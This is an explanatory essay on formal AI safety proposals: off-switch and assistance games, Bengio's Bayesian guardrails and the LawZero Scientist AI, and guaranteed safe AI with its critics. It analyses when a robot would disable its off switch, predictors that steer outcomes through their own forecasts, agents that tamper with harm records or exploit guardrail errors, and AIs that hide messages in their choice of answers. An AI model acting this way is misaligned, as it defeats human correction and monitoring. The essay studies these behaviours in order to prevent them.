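The robot's payoff depends on θ, which it can't see and has to work out from what H does. This also gives H a reason to teach the robot. Someone who likes a room at 22 degrees might turn the dial to 24 when the controller is new, because a smaller turn could look like an accident.

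### The off switch

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) shows how uncertainty can remove that reason.

Suppose a household robot could clear out a cupboard. On its evidence, there is a 60% chance that the cupboard is full of junk, in which case clearing it is worth 10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that it is full of keepsakes, in which case clearing it is worth −10. The robot has three options:

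- Clear the cupboard at once. This is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Tell the owner its plan and wait. The owner knows what is in the cupboard, so she lets the robot go ahead if it is junk and presses the off switch if it isn't. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is the best option, and it requires a working off switch. If U is the unknown value of the action to the owner, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

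Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

where E[U | U > 0] is the average value of the action in the cases where it is good, and E[−U | U < 0] is the average loss in the cases where it is bad. For the cupboard, Δ is the smaller of 6 and 4, which is 4. It can never be negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

This works only because the owner's choice depends on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to protect itself from lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Nate Soares and others, who tried to add a suitable reward for shutdown to a fixed goal. At best, this approach made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

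The theorem predicts an expected benefit to the person who holds the switch, calculated from the robot's own probabilities. Critics have objected to each of these qualifications.

### An owner who makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever is in the cupboard. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

If e is 0.1, waiting is worth 5. If e is 0.4, it is worth 2, the same as clearing the cupboard at once. Above 0.4, the robot does better by ignoring the owner.

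More generally, suppose the robot gives a probability p, above one half, that the action is good. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so waiting is better only if

e < 1 − p

The robot defers to its owner only while the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only if the owner is wrong at most 1% of the time.

Needless shutdowns matter more here than careless permission. If the owner's only mistake is to allow bad actions, waiting for her decision can't be worse than acting without it, because at worst she allows everything. But if she only errs by stopping good actions, the robot has a reason to disable the switch once she stops more than two thirds of them.

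Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The owner allows an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means a less rational owner. With β at 5, she errs about 12% of the time when 10 units are at stake, and 45% of the time when only 1 is. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

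Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how sharply the owner's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value. A correction is any choice that overrides the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure and the owner tends to choose what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular formula for human error, and finds that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

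A robot shouldn't always defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. The toddler's judgement is poor, so e is high, and the car knows what it should do, so 1 − p is low. An adult wrongly denied the off switch for the same reasons would find this much less acceptable.

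A designer could try to make the robot more cautious by programming in extra uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this with a population of imaginary customers. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### A robot that is confident and wrong

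The calculation relies on the robot's probabilities, which could be badly wrong. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the cupboard contains junk when the evidence supports only 60%, and the owner errs 5% of the time. The robot values acting at 9.8 and waiting at 9.4, so it disables the switch. At 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) describes similar cases, in which a programmer's error in the reward model removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

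A broad prior is meant to give some probability to every preference a person might have, so that the owner's behaviour can correct a poor starting guess. This helps a lot with preferences the designers thought to include. But if they left out the true θ, its probability is zero and no amount of evidence will raise it. The robot may then become very confident in whichever included θ best fits the owner's behaviour.

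Even a robot with a good prior will become less uncertain as it learns. Once it has learned all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them, which Arbital calls the problem of fully updated deference. An off switch is most valuable when a robot is confident but wrong about what its owner wants. A robot that really knows what its owner wants doesn't need one, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

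Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related gap in their game, where the owner is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could disable the switch and then look in the cupboard itself, that would be worth 6, while asking an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth only 5. So robots that are good at finding things out have the weakest incentive to defer, which is a drawback in a safety measure for very capable systems. A switch that the robot can't disable would avoid the problem, but the safety would then come from the switch rather than from the robot's incentive to defer.

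### What behaviour can reveal

To infer what people want from what they do, a robot needs a model of how they make mistakes. Kasparov's moves in a lost game, for example, may not show whether he played badly or took a bribe to lose. If the model is wrong, the robot will infer the wrong preferences. It might conclude that someone who keeps failing to quit smoking doesn't want to quit. What the smoker says and whether he buys nicotine patches are useful clues, though the robot has to interpret these too.

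Two papers in 2025 recast the off-switch problem as a signalling game, in which one player sends a message and the other responds. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* argues that an earlier reformulation left out the learning that Russell's principles require. In its version, the human sends the robot a record of choices, which contain errors because the human is only boundedly rational. The robot uses the record to estimate the human's preferences, then decides whether to act, shut down or defer.

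*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the same game to people whose preferences don't fit on a single scale. Preferences are incomplete if someone can't rank two options but isn't indifferent between them, as can happen with a career in music and one in law. They are non-Archimedean if no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. If a death counts as −1 million and a saved minute as 1, a robot will accept a death to save 2 million people a minute each, a trade many people would refuse no matter how many people saved a minute. But every journey carries some risk of death, so a robot that gave survival absolute priority could never drive anyone anywhere unless someone decided which risks were small enough to ignore.

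Even perfect rationality isn't enough if the robot knows things that the human doesn't. Suppose a hospital's software can install an update now or leave it. Only the software can tell whether the update is small or large, and only the manager knows whether the ward is quiet or busy. All four combinations are equally likely, and the value of installing the update in each is as follows.

| | Quiet ward | Busy ward |
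|---|---|---|
| Small update | 4 | 2 |
| Large update | 4 | −10 |

If the software always asks, the manager of a busy ward can't tell which kind of update it is. Allowing the update would be worth −4 on average, so she refuses. The average over all four cases is then 2. If the software installs small updates without asking and asks only about large ones, the average is 2.5. Both players are rational and have the same goal, yet the best policy bypasses the manager half the time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that this can happen in general.

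The software could tell the manager the size of the update, which would work here because the manager can understand the message. Explaining the software's reason for acting would be much harder if that reason were an argument no person could follow.

### More than one person

Assistance games usually include only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human for later work. Suppose a robot could drill a well that would benefit its owner by 10 units but harm a neighbour by 30 by lowering the water table. If the robot serves only its owner, it asks him, he agrees and the neighbour is harmed. The theorem still holds, because its guarantee covers only the owner.

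A designer could make the robot serve both people equally, so that the well is worth −20. But then the owner's permission and refusal are both poor guides to what the robot should do. If the robot could save the neighbour's crop (worth 30) by flooding the owner's path (worth −1), the owner might press the off switch. Obeying him would forgo a net gain of 29, so the robot would have a reason to disable the switch.

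Giving the switch to someone who represents everyone, such as a court, would restore the system's incentive to defer if that person's decisions tracked the total benefit. People who disagree about how to calculate that total (see the section on who should benefit) would then disagree about what the court should do. I would be surprised if any judge kept the error rate below 1%.

Some beings, such as hens, can't play because they can't consider a plan or press a switch, although a robot can learn something about their preferences from their behaviour. A human guardian could play on a hen's behalf. If the guardian's guesses about the hen's interests were no better than chance, e would be 0.5, and asking would be worth only 1 in the cupboard example, compared with 2 for acting without permission. Future people are in a worse position because they haven't yet done anything a robot could learn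 from.

### Larger games

Longer games are much harder to analyse than the cupboard, which involves only one decision. Early methods treated an assistance game as a planning problem whose size grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows θ. The method also works for humans who aren't fully rational. In the solutions, the human does teach the robot, as with the dial turned to 24, and the robot gets better results by interpreting the action as a lesson.

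According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier experiments involved about ten or fewer possible preference settings, small grids and unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* uses the block-building computer game Minecraft, with about 10^400 possible goals. The assistant helps a person construct a building without seeing the plan, and chooses where to help by predicting the person's actions and the likely rewards. Human players needed fewer actions of their own to finish a building with its help. This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful while unsure of the goal, but Minecraft players have a definite building in mind, and a misplaced block doesn't hurt anyone.

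People's preferences also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game of T rounds in which θ can change each round. It measures success by regret, which is roughly how much more reward the two players could have earned with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. If the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 870, their regret is 30. An algorithm learns well if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

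The model assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game starts, so people can change their minds over time, but the assistant cannot influence those changes. A real assistant could make its job easier by persuading people to want what it can already do, and the theorem does not cover that case.

### Blocking an action on a plausible doubt

A system with high expected benefit can still do a lot of harm. If the owner errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5 on average, but the robot still throws out her keepsakes in 4% of cases. If a system's mistakes could be irreversible, a designer would want to limit how likely they are.

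*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for such a limit. Its system weights each of many hypotheses about how the world works by its probability given the evidence so far. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability its hypothesis gave to what then happened and rescaling them all to add up to 1. Before an agent acts, a guardrail checks what the hypotheses predict and blocks the action if it could be too dangerous.

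Suppose an agent proposes to run a maintenance program on a hospital's records, and harm means losing some of them.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backups work | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The backups have failed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the last column, about 0.03. The cautious bound is the highest chance given by any plausible hypothesis, 0.3. If the hospital accepts a chance of harm of up to 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average will allow the program, and one that uses the cautious bound will block it.

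The average is the right figure for someone who trusts the weights and cares only about the long-run total. But one of the hypotheses is true. If the backups have failed, the real risk is 30% and the cautious guardrail protects the hospital. If the backups work, the guardrail has blocked a program with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing any harm.

### The theorem and its conditions

The guarantee depends on what counts as plausible. Let P* be the weight that the true hypothesis had at the start, and let δ be the chance of failure that we will accept for the guarantee itself. Choose a number α such that

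α < δ × P*

Then rank the hypotheses by their current weights. A hypothesis is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm given by any plausible hypothesis

In the hospital example, the failed-backups hypothesis is plausible if α is at most 0.1. If the two hypotheses started with equal weights and δ is 5%, the theorem requires α to be below 0.025, so the failed-backups hypothesis is plausible and the bound is 0.3. If α were 0.2, only the reassuring hypothesis would be plausible and the bound would be 0.001, but the theorem wouldn't support that bound.

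The theorem is true because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of that hypothesis's weight to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, someone could make money on average by buying at the start and selling if it reached that level. So the chance that the true hypothesis's weight ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most 5%. If the weight starts at 0.5 and α is below 0.025, there is at least a 95% chance that the true hypothesis always stays on the list.

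When the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, a simpler version of the guardrail uses only the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and harm. This is again the failed-backups hypothesis, so the bound is 0.3. But the theorem guarantees the bound only after "enough" observations, without giving a number. Independence is also unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

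All this requires the true hypothesis, or one that makes the same predictions, to be included from the start. Including more hypotheses makes that more likely, but also makes the guardrail block more actions. With a million equally weighted hypotheses and δ at 5%, α has to be below 1 in 20 million. A hypothesis with a weight of 1 in 10 million can then block an action, and for almost any useful action, someone could write down a strange hypothesis under which it is dangerous.

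Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the records of harm. The hypotheses "this is harmful" and "people will record this as harmful" make the same predictions as long as the recording works. After the first successful tampering, the evidence will favour the second hypothesis, which is wrong. Until then, both are plausible if α is small enough, so a guardrail that treats tampering as harmful could block the first attempt. This would help with the heating controller that replaces its thermometer readings with a constant 20, provided that someone had specified that a false reading counts as harm.

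The result limits the risk of each action and predicts nothing about benefit. A guardrail that blocks everything satisfies it perfectly.

### The exploding slot machine

To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with ten levers, each with ten on/off features. The agent knew each lever's features but not which ones affected its average payout, which left 1,024 hypotheses. It preferred levers with higher expected payouts, but a payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game. This imitates a business in which the most profitable choices are also the most dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

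With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that used the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005, which is so close to 0 that the guardrail would block almost everything. The theorem held in the test, but no tested setting made the cautious guardrail clearly better than the simpler one.

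The agent often blew up the machine when the guardrail allowed risks of up to 10% per turn, even when the guardrail calculated those risks from the true hypothesis. If every turn carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. Similarly, a hospital that allows each program a 5% risk of losing records should expect to lose some fairly soon if it runs many programs at that limit.

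For real systems, there are far too many hypotheses to check one by one, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the weights and find the worrying hypotheses. The network will make errors, and the agent might learn to propose actions that exploit them. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with excessive caution and the difficulty of turning a written description of harm into something a computer can assign probabilities to.

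### Scientist AI

Such a network has to report risks honestly, but if it had goals of its own, it could call a dangerous action safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. It would help human scientists, act as a guardrail for AI agents, and help researchers learn how to build superintelligent systems more safely. The paper suggests keeping it free of goals by choosing a training objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, and by asking some questions as hypotheticals.

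Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much more detailed design, which has three stages.

The first stage prepares the data. If a web page claims that a medicine cures colds, the system records that the page's author made the claim on a certain date, and keeps "this medicine cures colds" as a separate statement that may be true or false. It can record measurements and proofs as facts. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary language models can pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, by learning to continue what people write. This design instead treats a person's plea not to die as evidence about that person.

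In the second stage, developers train a predictor to estimate how likely each statement is, given all the data. A second program, the explainer, generates statements that may be relevant, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor assigns each one a probability. People can then inspect these steps. The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next.

In the third stage, ordinary code passes questions to the predictor and decides what to do with the answers. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates what the patch would do, and the surrounding code blocks it if the risk is too high. Any goals are in that code, where people can read them.

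### Forecasts without a stake

The most important requirement is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose its developers released forecasts, waited to see what happened and rewarded accuracy. If the predictor gives a bank a 20% chance of failing, customers stay calm and the chance is 20%. If it forecasts a 99% chance, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are correct, but the expected Brier score is 0.16 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. A lower score is better, so training would favour the forecast that causes the bank run.

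In LawZero's design, the predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so it gets no reward for making its forecasts come true. It can still predict what would happen if someone published either figure. The surrounding code then chooses between the two figures by a written rule, such as picking the one that leads to less harm.

Bengio and colleagues also express this requirement as a symmetry condition, but the condition has gaps. For example, suppose a counter moves one step left or right at a time, partly in response to forecasts. The condition prevents a predictor from steering the counter towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5, but it doesn't prevent steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They add that the condition is hard to check by testing a finished predictor.

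### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training starts from random parameters and could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem of 2026 gives a limit:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

When all the possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 1,000. If C is a million, the limit is 100%, so the theorem is useless.

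Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For a chatbot to seriously damage the mental health of 100 users, its guardrail might have to fail on 100 messages to each user. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for being dangerous.

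They give the 10^−20,000 only as an illustration. A predictor that wrongly classified flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, so the real figure could be closer to the chance of that one mistake. They reply that a mistake on this scale would usually worsen the predictor's training score and move it into a different group. But R has to be small in every group, including those with poor scores. Nobody has calculated R or C for a real system. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but they couldn't prove it by failing to find any.

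Small risks can also compound after deployment. If each of 1,000 answers multiplies the odds of a disaster by 1.01, together they multiply the odds by about 21,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. The developers would need a separate argument that limits on individual answers keep the total risk low.

The theorem covers only a predictor that becomes dangerous through training, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor. It also measures danger by what the data support, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

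### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has published much more theory than evidence from working systems. The 2026 design lists what the data-preparation stage must do but provides no finished method. Tests of whether the predictor can distinguish a claim from a fact are still to come. MATS's *LawZero*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, offers projects on preparing the data and estimating uncertainty, so central parts of the design are still research topics.

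The organisation had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). Its immediate aim is to build a guardrail that other companies can attach to their existing models, and it hasn't decided what its final product will be. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the main components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

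A guardrail for existing models is a sensible place to start, because people can compare its warnings with what happens. They could check how well calibrated it is on minor harms and how many useful actions it blocks, but not how well it predicts rare catastrophes. A guardrail would also leave the agent itself unchanged, with whatever goals it learned in training.

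## Guarantees relative to a model of the world

A guardrail on an agent whose goals nobody has checked is useful only if people have good reason to trust the guardrail. LawZero's guardrail would rely on a trained predictor, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof. In their framework, "guaranteed safe AI", an untrusted AI can propose anything, but a proposal takes effect only after a separate program has verified it against a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings.

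This approach aims directly at the kind of physical guarantee Goertzel wanted, without requiring anyone to read the agent's goals or keep them fixed. The guarantee is only as reliable as the description of the world it is based on.

### Three components

The framework has three parts:

- The world model describes how the surroundings respond to the AI's outputs. For the heating controller, it is the line of algebra that gives the next temperature.
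- The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, such as a room between 17 and 23 degrees.
- The verifier checks whether the system's outputs meet the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that they don't.

If M is the world model, the finished guarantee has the form

P_M(the system violates the specification) ≤ p

The subscript means that the probabilities come from M. A designer who isn't sure which of several models is right can make the limit hold for all of them.

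The world model, specification and verifier can each be more or less rigorous. The weakest option for the world model is to have no explicit model and leave the assumptions implicit in the training data. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret is a little better, a model that experts have audited is better still, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics are near the top of the scale. Specifications range from none to formal definitions that people can inspect. Verifiers are rated on the scale from 0 to 10 described earlier. Rigor in one part doesn't make up for a lack of it in another. For example, a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody can interpret doesn't show that the simulator matches the world.

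### A car and an obstacle

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car with run-time monitors and a backup controller. In a much simplified version, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The world model makes three assumptions:

- The brakes take at most half a second to act.
- They then reduce the car's speed by between 5 and 8 metres per second every second.
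- The sensor's measurement of the gap is wrong by at most 2 metres.

The specification is that the car never touches the obstacle. Under steady braking at a rate a, a car with speed v travels v² / 2a before it stops. Taking the worst case of each assumption, the verifier proves that an emergency stop will succeed if the measured gap is at least

0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 5) + 2

At 20 metres per second, this is 10 + 40 + 2, or 52 metres. The proof is the car's certificate.

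A neural network drives the car by proposing an action every half-second. A small program called a gatekeeper calculates where that action would leave the car. If the measured gap is 70 metres, driving on at the same speed would leave 60, so the gatekeeper allows it. Half a second later, the same proposal would leave only 50 metres, so the gatekeeper rejects it and the backup controller brakes. The true gap is then at least 58 metres, and the car needs at most 50 to stop.

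Nobody has proved anything about the neural network, which could propose full acceleration at every step without causing a collision. This matters because, according to Zac Hatfield-Dodds in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for today's verification tools. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely agrees, but points out that the proofs are about the world model.

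The certificate can also include probabilities. Suppose there is good evidence that the brakes fall short of the assumed range in at most 1 in 2 million emergency stops, and that the sensor is wrong by more than 2 metres in at most 1 in 2 million. Adding these rates gives an upper limit of 1 collision per million emergency stops, even if the two faults tend to occur together.

While the car drives, a run-time monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. If gentle braking shows that ice limits the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, the certificate no longer applies, because a stop from 20 metres per second could take 77 metres. The backup controller can then slow the car to 10 metres per second, a speed from which it can stop within 22 metres. But the monitor has to detect the ice early. If it first detects the ice during an emergency stop that begins 58 metres from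 an obstacle, the car may hit the obstacle.

### Accurate without being exact

According to the model, an emergency stop takes between 25 and 50 metres. If a real stop takes 31.4 metres, the model is still correct, even though nobody could have worked out that exact distance from it. The model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes every outcome that can really happen and possibly some that can't. If none of these outcomes is a collision, a real stop can't end in one.

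*In response to critiques* distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that such a model can include. The model can give a probability where there are good records, as there might be for brake faults. Otherwise, it can list the possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the guarantee then has to hold for all of them.

This helps to answer an objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) that a proof about the physical world would need detailed and complete data about the world's starting state, which is rarely available. For example, Google's scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes. But only an exact prediction needs such data. The car's designer needs to know the gap to within 2 metres, and nothing about the passengers' brains.

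Over-approximation makes a system too cautious. Suppose the model allows for a pedestrian stepping out two metres ahead of the car from behind any parked vehicle. The car would then have to pass every parked vehicle at about 9 km/h. If the designer leaves this possibility out, the car can go faster, but the model is no longer sound, because pedestrians do step out.

Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the reply to critics, called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. This criticism is too harsh for brakes and temperatures, which engineers have long modelled conservatively, but it is much more convincing for people. Another reader asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A third suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate anyone, but nobody knows what number would be safe.

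Limiting the number of bits is difficult because an AI could hide a message in its choice of answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules are equally acceptable, choosing one can convey 10 bits. A thousand such choices can convey 10,000 bits, enough for about 200 words of plain text. *In response to critiques* suggests requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a single correct answer, but a designer could add a strict tie-breaking rule so that only one answer is correct.

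### A proof about the wrong world

All these guarantees fail if the model is unsound. Let p be the verified limit on the chance of failure and q the chance that the model is unsound. In the worst case, an unsound model always leads to failure, so the total chance of failure is at most

(1 − q) × p + q

If p is one in a million and q is 1%, the total is 1.0001%, about 10,000 times the verified limit. A more precise p would hardly help, as with the safety case that put the risk at one in a million. Reducing q to 0.1%, however, would cut the total to about 0.1%.

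The worst case is often too pessimistic. For example, a model with a slightly wrong figure for the car's weight may never cause an accident. Run-time monitoring also lowers the total, to about 1 in 10,000 if the monitor detects 99% of dangerous modelling errors in time for the backup controller to prevent harm. But somebody has to estimate q and the monitor's success rate from experience, so the total is partly a forecast, even though it looks like a theorem. And if every car in a fleet uses the same unsound model, they may all fail at once, such as on the first icy morning.

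Hatfield-Dodds says that the framework only moves the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and why. Moving the problem is worthwhile when the world model is easier to check than the AI. Three assumptions about a car are much easier to check than billions of parameters, but a model of a national economy might be no easier to check than the AI that advises on it.

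He also thinks that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. The calculation above shows that even a correct proof needs a monitor, because the guarantee depends on a condition that the monitor tests. His objection works better against the word "guaranteed". One supporter of the research said in the same discussion that the name is a misnomer for an approach that provides some of several layers of protection.

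Dickson uses Mars missions to show how much risk a proof about software can leave out. About half of these missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

### Guarantees that expire

Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to cover only short periods at best. *In response to critiques* accepts that this may be true, but argues that short guarantees can be enough. The car's gatekeeper, for example, looks only half a second ahead, but it doesn't have to prove the whole journey safe as long as it always leaves the backup controller enough room to stop. A system could also have permission to run for a fixed period, then shut down unless the verifier approved another.

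This works only if there is a safe state within reach. The car can stop, but an aircraft in mid-flight can't, so its backup controller has to be able to fly and land it. No controller can reverse an action like releasing a virus from a laboratory, so a proof about the next half-second is of little use there. The verifier would have to cover the consequences for as long as they mattered, and world models are weakest at long forecasts.

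### The claim that proof is the only path

Eight months before the framework appeared, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a much stronger claim in the subtitle of *Provably safe systems*, calling provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI".

No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be extremely hard. The checker for the MetaMath proof system is only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and run the program only if a simple, trusted checker accepts the proof. Computer scientists call such software "proof-carrying code".

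Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to machines. Powerful chips would run only proof-carrying code. "Provable contracts", built into secure hardware, would control drones, laboratories and factories, and would check for compliance before every action. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a separate proof of safety, so the attackers would have to defeat all of them. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explains that "provable" here means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not that the proof is good enough to persuade a judge.

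The claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI can mean two things. It is true by definition if a controllable AGI is one with a proof of safety. The more interesting version is that any complex system without a proof probably has a flaw, and that a powerful AI will find and exploit it. This is plausible for large programs, which usually have flaws. But a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of anything that follows from a set of axioms, but a fact about a real machine may not follow from anyone's axioms about it. People can also keep some control over an AI without a proof, for example by limiting what it can access.

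The argument is most convincing for computer security. Attackers search systematically for flaws, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a formal specification that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials is quite easy to write. Specifying "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder, and they leave that problem until people have solved easier ones.

Their plan has two other weak points. They expect AI to rewrite what neural networks have learned as ordinary code, so that most powerful programs in use will not be neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The plan also needs a global standard for powerful hardware. Omohundro later worried that even models small enough to run on phones might cause harm, which would make such a standard harder to enforce. In *Regulating AGI*, he still prefers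 provable contracts to legal liability, because an AGI could hide where it came from and leave nobody to sue.

### Safe DNA and the meaning of harm

The proposal for DNA machines drew the most criticism. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

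The defenders gave two different answers. Omohundro said that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only need to show that the machine couldn't make anything else. *In response to critiques* proposes comparing every protein a virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus can't infect anyone. This is another over-approximation, and it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

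Omohundro's version is far easier to verify, because a computer can compare a sequence with a list exactly. The board has to judge the biology instead, and researchers have to wait for it to approve anything new. The protein test could assess new sequences, but it needs a reliable model of how proteins interact, and it covers only one way of doing harm. Dickson points out that somebody could use gene editing to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell.

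Both answers replace "harm" with something narrower that a machine can check. That is usually the right way to write a specification, but it isn't always possible. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so Dickson doubts that anyone could define misinformation well enough for a proof. *In response to critiques* concedes the point about chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. It recommends the approach for areas with well-understood science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

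That concession matters a great deal for predicting the effects of a general system, because such a system will spend much of its time talking to people. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters discuss closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and powerful general AI when asked why it is important. Supporters reply that people could use the same method to build many narrow applications, which together would handle a wide range of tasks. But each application would need its own world model and specification, and certifying an AI's plans for a power grid would provide no assurance about its advice to a lonely teenager.

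Dickson's last objection, a practical one, is that someone who receives a proof about a machine also needs to know that the proof describes the machine in front of them and that the machine has no hidden faults or backdoors. A user of a chatbot on a distant server can inspect even less. *In response to critiques* suggests using tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These would help, but people would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer or find a way to inspect its work.

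### Could the idea itself be dangerous?

On 21 May 2024, eleven days after the framework paper appeared, Goertzel published the essay *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. He had doubted for years that provably safe AGI was feasible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his view that only a "fictitious" AGI that needed an impossible amount of computing power could be proven in advance to stay close to its initial goal.

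Dalrymple and colleagues avoid part of that difficulty by verifying an AI's outputs instead of its mind, but they still face Goertzel's older worry that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. *In response to critiques* deals with this by limiting the approach to AIs that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This limit is sensible, but it excludes the most capable systems anyone might build, and a developer would need a way to tell when a system had passed it.

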